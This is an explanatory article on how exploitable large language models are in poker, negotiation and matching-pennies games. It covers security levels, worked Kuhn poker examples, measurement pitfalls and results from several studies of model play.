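# How exploitable large language models are in poker, negotiation and bluffing games

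## What a policy guarantees, and when it is security-dominated

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties, called players, make choices that affect one another. A player can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Bonanno (2015) dates the discipline to work by the mathematicians Ernst Zermelo in 1913 and John von Neumann in 1928, and credits the breakthrough to von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

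A large language model can play a game when someone describes the state of the game to it in text and treats its reply as a move. Researchers have had such models play matching games, poker, bargaining games and bluffing games. Exploitability is the usual measure of how much a model could lose to an opponent who learns its habits and plays against them. It is based on the payoff that a way of playing guarantees against the most damaging opponent it could meet.

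### Games, payoffs and mixed strategies

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Payoffs represent what a player is trying to get, which need not be money. Bonanno's example is the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000; if only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing; if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about her own winnings never does worse by stealing. If she would rather see both go home with $50,000, her payoffs are different, so she is playing a different game, in which stealing can leave her worse off. When the player is a language model, the experimenter sets the payoffs (chips won, money saved for the person it acts for), and the analysis does not depend on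 whether the model "wants" them.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in two-player poker with no house fee. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or lose together. In trade, for example, a good deal leaves both sides better off than no deal.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the player could face. Many textbooks call this a "strategy". The same language model may follow a different policy when given a different prompt, different tools, or a different record of earlier play.

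A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. *Individual Optimization*, a set of lecture notes, uses an umbrella to explain why someone might want to randomise. Each morning Alice either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home. Carrying it is worth 5 to her in rain and 2 in sunshine, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 3 in sunshine. If she always carries it, she gets at least 2. If she tosses a coin each morning to decide, she averages 2.5 in rain (halfway between 5 and 0) and 2.5 in sunshine (halfway between 2 and 3), so the coin guarantees her a higher average than either action alone.

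A best response is a policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

### Security level, security value and exploitability

Write u(p, q) for the average payoff of a player who uses policy p against an opponent who uses policy q. The security level of p is the payoff it is sure of against the worst possible opponent:

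s(p) = the minimum of u(p, q) over all opponents q

To find this minimum, we need to check only opponents who do not randomise. The payoff against an opponent who randomises is a weighted average of the payoffs against the opponent's separate actions, and an average is never lower than its lowest term. If Alice carries the umbrella on a fraction p of days, she averages 5p in rain and 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p in sunshine. Her security level is the smaller of these two numbers. It increases with p until p is one half, where both equal 2.5, and then decreases.

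The security value is the highest security level that any policy in the game can reach:

v = the maximum of s(p) over all policies p

For Alice, v is 2.5. A policy's exploitability is v − s(p), the amount by which its guarantee falls short of that maximum, so it is never negative. Always carrying the umbrella has an exploitability of 0.5. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (2016) uses this formula for two-player games whose payoffs always add up to the same total.

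The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, makes v a natural yardstick in two-player zero-sum games. The number v is the most a player can guarantee if the opponent knows the player's policy and responds in the most damaging way. By the theorem, v is also the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to if the opponent commits to a policy first and the player responds as well as possible. The two are equal provided that both sides may randomise and the number of actions is finite. The umbrella example shows why randomising matters. Without it, Alice can guarantee only 2, while with a perfect forecast she would always get at least 3. If it rains at random on one day in six, she averages 2.5 whether or not she carries the umbrella, so no policy of hers does better, and both calculations give 2.5. In two-player zero-sum games, it is also true that a policy belongs to some Nash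 equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is zero.

Sources use different terms for these quantities. *Problem Set #1* (2010), a handout for a university course, uses "security level" for the worst payoff of a single option, which corresponds to s(p). Zhang and Morsky (2024), in *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control*, use the same term for v. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls a policy that reaches v a "maximin strategy", while other works call it a "security strategy".

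A policy p is strictly security-dominated when another available policy p′ has a strictly higher security level (s(p′) > s(p)). This is a working definition based on the standard security level. The phrase does not seem to be in published use, as searches of the web, research preprints and news found no instance of it. Two papers define related terms. *Beyond admissibility* (2018) calls a strategy "worst-case optimal" when its guaranteed payoff equals the best guarantee available, so a policy is strictly security-dominated exactly when it is not worst-case optimal. *Addressing Expensive Multi-objective Games with Postponed Preference Articulation via Memetic Co-evolution* (2017) defines "worst-case domination" as a relation between sets of payoffs, for games in which each player has several objectives.

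Strict dominance, a much older idea, is more demanding. A policy p is strictly dominated when some p′ earns strictly more than p against every opponent. Strict dominance implies strict security dominance, and the proof takes one line. Let q′ be the opponent against whom p′ does worst. Then

s(p′) = u(p′, q′) > u(p, q′) ≥ s(p)

The strict inequality in the middle holds because p′ earns more than p against every opponent, including q′, and the last step holds because s(p) is the lowest payoff p can receive. The argument needs a worst opponent to exist, and one always does when there are finitely many actions. If p′ only does at least as well as p against every opponent, the same steps give s(p′) ≥ s(p), which is not enough to show that p is security-dominated. *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, a chapter of lecture notes, proves the related result that a strategy at least as good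 as every alternative against every opponent is always a security strategy.

The converse is false, as Alice's example shows. The coin toss guarantees 2.5 and always carrying the umbrella guarantees 2, so always carrying it is strictly security-dominated. But when it rains, no policy does better than carrying the umbrella, so no policy beats always carrying it in all weathers.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy p is security-dominated exactly when its exploitability is above zero. This is because the best guarantee is v, so some policy guarantees more than p exactly when s(p) is below v. The label doesn't measure the size of the loss, since it applies both to a policy that gives away a thousandth of a chip per hand and to one that gives away the stack.

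### Matching pennies

Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, the player who wants a match wins 1 from the other; if they differ, that player loses 1.

Suppose the player who wants a match shows heads 70% of the time. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the coins match 70% of the time, so the player averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Against an opponent who always shows tails, the player averages −0.4, which is the policy's security level. Tossing a fair coin averages 0 against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more than 0, because the opponent can also toss a fair coin, so the security value is 0 and the exploitability of the 70% policy is 0.4. The 70% policy is therefore strictly security-dominated, and so is showing heads 51% of the time, which has an exploitability of 0.02.

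Exploitability is the most an opponent could win on average, and an actual opponent may win less. For example, an opponent who tosses a fair coin wins nothing on average from the 70% player, however long they play.

Zhang and Morsky analyse a lopsided version of the game in which a policy can be security-dominated and still never lose money on average. The favoured player receives 2 when the choices match and loses 1 or 3 when they differ, depending on who chose which action. If she chooses her first action with probability 3/8, she guarantees an average of 1/8 whatever her opponent does. Any probability between 1/3 and 2/5 guarantees an average of at least 0, and they call this range her "safety band". Every policy in the band except the one at 3/8 is strictly security-dominated.

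*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which has language models play an asymmetric form of the game, reports the opponent's gain as a percentage of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. That percentage must be converted before it can be compared with 0.4 of a penny.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, a poker game with three cards that is small enough to solve by hand, is a regular test for language models. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) and *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) both use it.

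The deck is a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card; the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks (passes) or bets one more chip. After a bet, the opponent either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the opponent can also check, which ends the betting, or bet one chip. If the opponent bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card takes the pot. The winner gains two chips if there was a bet and a call, and one chip otherwise.

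A sensible-looking policy for the first player is to bet every king and check every queen and jack. If the second player then bets, the first player folds a jack and calls with a queen one time in three.

Under this policy, the first player always bets with a king and checks with any other card. An opponent who knows this folds a queen or a jack to a bet and loses only one chip. After a check, an opponent with the king bets, because the first player sometimes calls with a queen. An opponent with the jack knows that the first player has the queen and bluffs, because the first player folds it two times in three. An opponent with the queen knows that the first player has the jack, and wins one chip by either checking or betting.

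The table lists the six equally likely deals. The last column gives the first player's payoffs, again against a best response, when the only change is that the first player checks the king and then calls any bet.

| First player's card | Opponent's card | Play when the first player bets kings | Payoff when betting kings | Payoff when checking kings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | bet, fold | +1 | +1 |
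| King | Jack | bet, fold | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | check, bet, call one time in three | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | check, bluff, call one time in three | 0 | +1 |
| Jack | King | check, bet, fold | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | Queen | check, check | −1 | −1 |
| Average per hand | | | −2/9 | −1/18 |

The payoff of −4/3 comes from losing two chips a third of the time and one chip the rest. The payoff of 0 comes from winning two chips a third of the time and losing one chip otherwise.

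The player who bets kings guarantees −2/9 of a chip per hand, and the player who checks them guarantees −1/18. When the first player checks kings, the opponent no longer profits from bluffing with the jack. The bluff gains one chip on average when the first player holds the queen and loses one extra chip when the first player holds the king. These two deals are equally likely, so the gain and loss cancel out. Betting the queen is even worse for the opponent, because only the king calls it.

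To show that −1/18 is the security value, we need an opponent against whom no first player can do better. One such opponent always bets or calls with the king. With the queen, the opponent checks after a check and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, the opponent bluffs after a check one time in three and folds to a bet. The first player can collect at most 7/3 in total over the two deals in which they hold the king, either by betting or by checking and calling. The best total over the two queen deals is −2/3, which comes from checking, and the best over the two jack deals is −2. These totals sum to −1/3 over the six deals, or −1/18 a hand, which is therefore the security value. The exploitability of the king-betting policy is 2/9 − 1/18 = 1/6 of a chip per hand.

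The two first players differ only in how they handle the king, and betting the best card in the deck does not look like a mistake. Yet the whole loss arises in a deal where the first player does not hold the king. Because this player always bets the king, a check now reveals that they don't have it, so an opponent can bluff with the jack without risking a call from a king. The first player still calls with the queen one time in three, but that is too seldom to make the bluff unprofitable.

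This flaw also might not show against a strong opponent. The opponent constructed in the proof plays an equilibrium policy, and against it the king-bettor loses exactly 1/18 a hand, the same as perfect play would. Only an opponent that adapts to the king-bettor wins more than that, which is one reason exploitability is difficult to estimate for a language model. No policy strictly dominates betting kings, because betting them is a best response to an opponent who calls every bet and never bets.

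The exploiting policy can itself be exploited, because it folds every queen to a bet and bluffs with every jack. A first player who notices can bet jacks, check kings as a trap and call with queens, and so win 1/3 of a chip per hand. The exploiting policy's security level is therefore −1/3, while the security value for the second seat is +1/18. Its exploitability is the difference, 7/18, which is more than twice that of the policy it exploits.

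In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) built twelve artificial opponents for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and computed each one's exploitability exactly. It ranged from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand, the big blind being the customary unit of stakes in poker. All twelve are strictly security-dominated. The most exploitable, a reckless raiser, could lose 1.26 big blinds per hand, but it lost only about 0.02 to an equilibrium policy, well within the noise of the sample. It lost 0.84 to the program that the researchers had trained to adapt to its opponents.

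Published figures for exploitability can differ by a factor of two simply because of convention. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a complete set of policies, one per player, by averaging how much each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. That average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Other researchers report the sum of these gains, called NashConv. If the king-bettor plays the equilibrium opponent from the proof, the opponent could gain 1/6 by switching and the king-bettor could gain nothing. NashConv is then 1/6 and the average is 1/12, although the king-bettor's own exploitability is 1/6 in both cases.

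### When the label is no verdict

In a zero-sum game, the worst possible opponent is one who plays well, since whatever hurts the player helps the opponent. This is not true in general-sum games, where the minimum in s(p) still ranges over every opponent, including those who would harm themselves to hurt the player. Players who maximise their security level ignore what the other side wants and treat every game as if it were zero-sum. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that the literature therefore regards such play as too defensive outside strictly competitive games.

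The stag hunt is a familiar example. Two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses stag receives 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who chooses hare receives 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag guarantees only 0 and hunting hare guarantees 3, so hunting stag is strictly security-dominated. Yet it is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt stag, since neither can gain by switching to hare, and this gives each hunter more than the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. Stag is the right choice for a hunter who thinks the chance of the other hunting stag is above three in four. A test that penalized a policy for hunting stag would penalize it for cooperating.

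The price of safety can be far higher than 1. *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* describes a coordination game in which two players can get 100 each, but get only 1 each if both choose their safest single action. (Randomising raises the payoff they can guarantee only to just under 2.) The same chapter gives a contrasting example, a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. If both take the safe action, each gets 100, while in either equilibrium without randomising, one driver gets 101 and the other gets 1. So when interests are mixed, a high security level may go with a good outcome or a poor one.

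Ismail shows that a small change to a game can make a reasonable policy security-dominated. He starts from a game in which a player can guarantee an average of 3 by mixing two actions equally. He then gives each side one more action, "trick", which always pays 0 to whoever plays it. If the opponent plays trick, the player's original actions pay slightly less than 0, say −0.01. The old mixture now guarantees only −0.01, so always playing trick security-dominates it. The mixture still earns as much as before against the opponent's original actions. The opponent can inflict the loss only by accepting 0 from trick, when its original actions would earn it 3 or 7 against the mixture. An opponent with any interest in its own payoff would not play trick.

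Worst-case reasoning is still useful in general-sum games. Zhang and Morsky list cases where the opponent is irrational, malicious or prone to error, or where the player does not fully know the details of the game. They suggest that the player then set the lowest payoff it can tolerate, which may be below v, and use its remaining freedom to exploit what it learns about the opponent.

Bargaining is also general-sum, and calling a bargaining policy security-dominated can identify a real flaw. For example, a buyer might value a good at 100 but let a persuasive seller talk them into paying 110. The buyer then loses 10, so their security level is −10 or lower. With a price cap, the same buyer would walk away wherever the old policy would have accepted a price above 100. Walking away leaves the buyer at 0, so the capped buyer never finishes below 0. No buyer can guarantee more than 0, because a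 seller may refuse to sell at any price. The security value is therefore 0, and the buyer without the cap is strictly security-dominated.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who switches to hare gives up a payoff of 1 whenever the other hunter would have gone for the stag. The capped buyer, by contrast, gives up nothing with any seller, because it still makes every purchase at 100 or less, and every purchase above 100 was a loss. That is a good reason to want the cap, whatever one thinks of worst-case reasoning. But the cap doesn't show skill at bargaining. A buyer who always pays exactly 100 has a security level of 0, the highest possible, so it is not security-dominated even though it earns nothing.

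Studies of negotiation often use "exploitable" more loosely than v − s(p). *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, for instance, quantifies exploitability in auctions, markets and public goods games by comparing language models' outcomes with equilibrium predictions and with results against rational and adversarial opponents. Such a finding may reflect profits the model missed with an ordinary counterpart, so it is not necessarily an estimate of v − s(p).

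With three or more players, the security level is defined the same way, but the minimum is now taken over everything the other players can do together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who is the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two. If all three toss fair coins, each averages 0, and nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two of them agree to show the same side as each other every round, a third who tosses a fair coin is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. No policy guarantees more than that, so the security value is −1, below the 0 that each player averages when all three toss fair coins. The minimax theorem also no longer applies in its simple form, because two opponents who randomise independently cannot hold a third who knows their policies below 0.

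A guarantee against a coalition is a strict standard for a table of strangers, but measures that consider one deviating player at a time can be too lenient. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest, describes how agents could show low exploitability without being good at the game if they all played moves fixed in advance and united to defeat anyone who deviated.

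## How exploitability is measured when the player is a language model

The king-bettor's policy in Kuhn poker can be stated in one sentence, so finding its exploitability took only arithmetic. Because a language model comes with no such description, researchers must decide exactly which policy they are measuring, estimate the probability of every move in every situation, and then search for the strategy that wins the most against it.

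### Fixing the policy

A model's policy depends on the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning before each answer, as well as on the prompt, the tools and the record of earlier play. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had four models play card games on identical deals with a small and a large reasoning budget. All four won more chips with the larger budget, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips a game, but only the largest gain was statistically significant.

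The software around the model also affects its measured exploitability. In the same study, a program read each reply and played a random legal move if it could not find a legal move in the reply. This happened on at most 0.33% of any model's moves. A program that misread more replies could make a model look worse at poker than it is, and better at matching pennies, where random play cannot be exploited.

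Seeing past rounds can make a player much easier to exploit. Suppose the player who wants a match in matching pennies keeps the same side after a win and switches after a loss. An opponent who knows this rule can predict every move after the first and win each of those rounds. The player then switches every time, so it shows heads in half the rounds, as a fair coin would on average, but it loses 1 per round while the coin would break even on average. The player could not follow this rule without a record of past rounds. A record can also help a player spot an opponent's habits. Shadarevian and colleagues' matches are single deals with no memory of earlier ones, so they measure neither effect.

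### Recovering the probabilities

An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart and so must treat in the same way. In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two positions form one information set. Each player has six information sets (three cards in two betting situations), and fully describing a player's policy requires a probability for each.

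An experimenter can get these probabilities by sending the model the same prompt many times and counting its moves, or by asking it for percentages. The two methods can give different results. When asked for percentages, the model describes good play, which it may know from poker books. When asked for a move, it has to choose one, and without a tool for drawing random numbers, the only randomness comes from how it selects each word. If its reasoning nearly always reaches the same conclusion, it nearly always makes the same move, regardless of the percentages it would have stated. An experimenter can also take the stated percentages and draw the move with a random number generator. This combination is a valid agent, but it may be far less exploitable than the model choosing alone.

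Counting moves makes good players look exploitable when the sample is small. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times, the share of heads differs from one half by 0.12 on average. Treating that share as the player's policy in matching pennies gives an average exploitability of about 0.25 per round, when the true figure is 0. With a thousand tosses, the estimated exploitability still averages about 0.025. When Shadarevian and colleagues compared models' moves with the equilibrium probabilities, they sent each prompt ten times and subtracted the gap that a perfect randomiser would show in ten answers. They also found that the Google models' ten answers were repeats, because those requests used a fixed random seed.

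### Exact best responses, exploiters and opponent pools

Once the probabilities have been estimated, a program can find an exact best response to them by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's information sets, it weights every position by the chance that the cards and the fixed player's moves lead there. It then averages each action's payoff over those positions and keeps the action with the highest average. For example, when the king-bettor checks to an opponent holding the jack, all the weight falls on the position where the king-bettor has the queen, and the program chooses to bluff because bluffing has a higher payoff there than checking. Doing this at every information set gives the payoff of the most damaging opponent, and therefore the exploitability. The only remaining error comes from the estimated probabilities.

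If the game is too large for this, researchers can train an exploiter against the fixed policy. Against any opponent q, the player earns u(p, q), which is at least s(p), so the exploiter's profit relative to the value of the game, v − u(p, q), is a lower bound on exploitability. A small profit may mean that the policy is sound or that the exploiter learned badly. Researchers should freeze the exploiter and score it on new games. If they pick the best of many exploiters by training results, they partly select for luck, and the measured profit can exceed v − u(p, q).

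An exploiter can win much less than a best response would. The adaptive program that played Caen and colleagues' reckless raiser won only two thirds of what a best response would have won, so a bound based on it would have been a third too low. Shadarevian and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models as the exploiters. They had three models write complete playing programs for 20 games, then had other models play against those programs. In the five games where they computed the best response exactly, they scored play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.02 and 1.01 when they could read the opponent's program, which is perfect exploitation within sampling error, but 0.81 and 0.71 when they could not. These models had no memory of earlier deals, so an exploiter that trains over many games might do better.

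Many studies instead score an agent by its average result against a fixed pool of opponents. A winning score gives neither the agent's exploitability nor a useful bound on it. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, the winner takes 1 from the loser, and every opponent in the pool always plays rock. An agent that always plays paper wins every game and scores +1. But it would lose every game to an opponent that always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. An agent that plays each move with equal probability scores 0 against the pool and has an exploitability of 0. Ranking agents by this score therefore puts the most exploitable agent above one that cannot be exploited. Adding opponents to the pool would reveal the first agent's weakness only if some of them played scissors.

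*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes search programs that a language model wrote and improved. The programs competed against a fixed opponent until they became too strong for it, and then the best program replaced it. One component of these programs uses the opponent's actions to guess its hidden cards. Switching this component on raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's dice. An opponent who knows about the guessing can choose actions that make the guesses wrong.

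Researchers often use different tests for larger games. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports exploitability for Leduc poker and two small board games with hidden moves, but only head-to-head winnings for Battleship and no-limit hold'em. The winner of such a match may still be highly exploitable.

### Conventions and the random-play yardstick

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is the sum of the exploitabilities in the two seats. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) halve it in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* and describe the result as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. Averaging over seats removes any advantage built into one seat. In 3×3 Dark Hex, for example, which is one of their games, the first mover can always win, so even a perfect second player loses every game to a perfect opponent.

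We can compare these numbers with the exploitability of random play. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a software library of games with hidden information, reports that a player who chooses among the legal actions with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.4583 in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc poker. We can check the Kuhn figure by hand using the table, which gives the average payoff of a best response to random play for each card the best responder might hold.

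| Best responder's card | Payoff acting first | Payoff acting second |
|---|---|---|
| King | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Queen | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Jack | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Average per hand | 1/2 | 5/12 |

Even a player holding the jack should bet if nobody has bet yet, because a random opponent folds half the time. The two averages add up to a NashConv of 11/12, half of which is 0.4583. Reddi and colleagues therefore use the halved convention. A paper that reports NashConv would give 0.9167 for the same player.

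A player's exploitability in a single seat must be compared with that of random play in the same seat. A random first player loses 5/12 to a best response, while the seat's security value is −1/18, so its exploitability is 13/36, or about 0.36. The king-bettor's exploitability of 1/6 is a little under half of that. In Leduc poker, the search programs' exploitabilities of 0.91 and 1.21 are 38% and 51% of the figure for random play.

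The Kuhn and Leduc figures are not comparable with each other in raw chips, because the pots in Leduc are larger.

### Exact computation in games with millions of information sets

Kuhn and Leduc poker are small enough that an agent meets the same few situations repeatedly and can learn precise probabilities for each. Rudolph and colleagues argue that this is a different skill from playing well in situations the agent has never seen, which large games require. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five larger games, each with about 6 million to 27 million information sets. One is a version of Liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are forms of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

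The main difficulty is memory. The version of Hex mentioned above has 19 billion states but only 6 million information sets. The programs store a policy as the probability of each sequence of the player's own moves, which takes far less space than storing the full tree. They also generate payoffs when needed instead of storing them. In Liar's dice, the players roll only once and every bid is public, so the programs can process each bidding history once for all rolls. In the board games, they divide the 81 pairs of opening moves among several processor threads. A computation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

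Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare seven training algorithms over 7,000 runs. Algorithms designed for games with hidden information did not beat general-purpose ones. All the agents were neural networks that directly output a probability for every action. Estimating a language model's policy from a thousand answers at each of 6 million information sets would take 6 billion requests. The best response is now quick to compute in games of this size, so the obstacle for language models is estimating the policy.

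### Noise in card games

When researchers can't compute the average payoff, they have to play hands and average the results, which takes many hands because of luck. Against its exploiter, the king-bettor loses 2/9 of a chip per hand on average, but the standard deviation of a single hand is 1.13 chips. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 of a chip takes about 12,800 hands.

Variance reduction gives the same precision with fewer hands. If the experimenter deals each of the six card combinations equally often, instead of at random, about 3,700 hands are enough, because the only remaining randomness is whether the king-bettor calls with the queen.

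Larger games have too many deals for this, but two players can play each deal twice, swapping seats in between, so that each gets the good cards once. If both follow the same deterministic policy, the two results cancel exactly. Otherwise, much of the luck of the deal still cancels. Shadarevian and colleagues play all their matches in such pairs.

### Whether a score in one game predicts another

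Kuhn poker's solution was published in the 1950s, so a model might play it well from memory and do poorly in an unfamiliar game. To test how well results carry over, Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a program that generates new two-player zero-sum card games by combining betting rounds, auctions, hidden roles and chances to peek at cards. One game has an eight-card deck and lets players pay to see their opponent's card between betting rounds. At the showdown, a pair of jacks adds 3 points to a hand and each king subtracts 3.

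The generator tried 12,351 games and kept 2,000, rejecting those that ran too long, favoured one seat too heavily or had rules that hardly ever mattered. The researchers picked 50 varied games and measured five things about each:

- the number of distinct situations
- how far the best action depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds
- how far it depends on the opponent
- the benefit of planning around one's own cards
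- the cost of small errors

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September, for a total of 40,412 matches. The researchers rated each model by its chip margin relative to the average model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 chips a game. GPT-5.4 (+0.64), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both +0.63) followed, with scores too close to rank. Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56, far behind Qwen 3.5 at −0.55. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large in the eight hardest games as in all 50.

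The ranking of the models carried over well to new games. Before running ten new games from the same generator, the researchers predicted each model's strength, and the predicted order matched the results with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement). They also built six different kinds of games, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The rankings from the individual games had correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 with the original ranking, and the ranking from all six together had a correlation of 0.95. In the negotiation, the five weaker models accepted all but one of the deals that left the accepting side worse off than no deal.

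A single game predicts the ranking fairly well, but an average over many games predicts it much better. General ability explains only part of this. LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, agreed with the six new games at 0.72.

A model's strength can still vary unexpectedly between similar games. The researchers predicted each model's strength in every game from its results in the other 49, assuming that similar games give similar results. Their measure of unevenness, "local jaggedness", is the typical size of the prediction errors after removing sampling noise, as a fraction of the spread of payoffs under random play. It was 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.17 for Qwen 3.5 and at most 0.12 for every other model. Differences below about 0.1 are too small to establish from the data.

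All of these ratings are scores against a pool of opponents, so they have the same weakness as in the rock-paper-scissors example. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra finished almost a chip below average. It bluffed with the jack, as the equilibrium sometimes requires, but Llama called with the queen every time, and Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Against different opponents, the same policy could have scored well.

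The researchers came closer to measuring exploitability in 27 games they could solve. In these games, the five frontier models broke even with an equilibrium player, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal. Breaking even with an equilibrium player is weak evidence that a model is hard to exploit, as the king-bettor example shows.

They therefore looked at the situations where the equilibrium requires a random choice and sent each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra gave more than one answer in only 9% of these situations. They then calculated what a best response could gain if the model followed the equilibrium everywhere else. The gain was about 0.02 chips a deal against Astra, 0.06 against the top models on average and 0.13 against the weakest. These figures cover only the failure to randomise, in games small enough to solve.

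### What "how often" counts

The rate at which language models play badly can be a share of models, games, decisions or matches, and these figures are not interchangeable. None of the models randomised as the equilibrium strategy requires, so 100% of models failed, even though the resulting loss was at most a small fraction of a chip.

Results reported as a share of games depend on which games the researchers could score. Shadarevian and colleagues also checked whether each decision was among the best available, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. They could do this for only two of the 16 games in the hardest third. Frontier models made such decisions 98% of the time in the easiest third and 93% in the hardest, while the weakest models dropped from 89% to 69%.

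A high share of good decisions does not rule out a costly weakness. The king-bettor would score 100% on this test.

The share of matches lost doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss. A player that wins 3 chips in a third of its hands and loses 1 chip in the rest loses most hands but makes a profit. Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the twelve models by wins as well as by chips, and the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.77.

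## Matching pennies and other games of simultaneous choice

Matching pennies requires a player to pick the right probability for each side of the coin and to choose unpredictably at that probability. The game has so few situations that a few dozen answers per prompt give a usable estimate of a model's policy. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster of Western University tested these two skills separately in six models.

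### An uneven game and its equilibrium

Foster used a lopsided version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had tried on human subjects. One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom while the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Row wants Top to meet Left or Bottom to meet Right, and Column wants the opposite. This is one version, with prizes in dollars:

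| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row 80, Column 10 | Row 10, Column 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 10, Column 20 | Row 20, Column 10 |

Two other versions replace the 80 with a 40 or a 20 and are otherwise identical. Foster also multiplied all the prizes by 10 and by 100, which made little difference to the models' choices. The models received no money.

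In equilibrium, each player must randomise, which players are willing to do only if both of their actions pay the same on average. Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column then averages 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p from Right. These are equal when p is one half, so Row must play Top half the time. Row's $80 prize doesn't affect p, because p has to make Column indifferent, and that depends only on Column's prizes.

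The $80 prize affects Column's play instead. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row averages 10 + 70q from Top and 20 − 10q from Bottom. These are equal when q is 1/8, compared with 1/4 in the $40 version and 1/2 in the $20 version. As Row's big prize grows, Row should keep tossing a fair coin while Column plays Left less often. If Row plays Top more than half the time because of the $80, Column has a reason to play Right every time, which leaves Row with $10 whenever Row plays Top.

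At equilibrium in the $80 game, Row averages $18.75 and Column $15, but neither player's equilibrium policy guarantees that average. Row's fair coin yields only $15 if Column always plays Right, while playing Top one time in eight yields $18.75 whatever Column does. The fair coin is Row's only equilibrium policy, yet it is strictly security-dominated. This can happen because the $80 game is not zero-sum. Only the $20 version is, because its two prizes always add up to $30. In the other versions, a Column player who switches to always playing Right may hurt Row without gaining anything.

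### How the models and the human subjects played

Foster's prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and listed the earnings for every outcome. It did not mention equilibrium, suggest randomising or tell the model to maximise its earnings. Each game came in 12 wordings, which varied the letters used for the actions and the order they were listed in. With three versions, three prize scales and two roles, this made 216 prompts.

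The three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) answered each prompt 40 times, for 8,640 decisions in each condition. Three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) answered each prompt 10 times, for 2,160 decisions. The models made each decision in a new conversation. The table gives the percentage of choices when the models reasoned in writing first and had no tools.

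| Player | Top, $40 game | Top, $80 game | Left, $40 game | Left, $80 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
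| Human subjects | not tested | 96 | not tested | 16 |

All 24 of the models' percentages differ from equilibrium by more than chance would explain. When playing as Row, every model went for its own large prize, like the human subjects.

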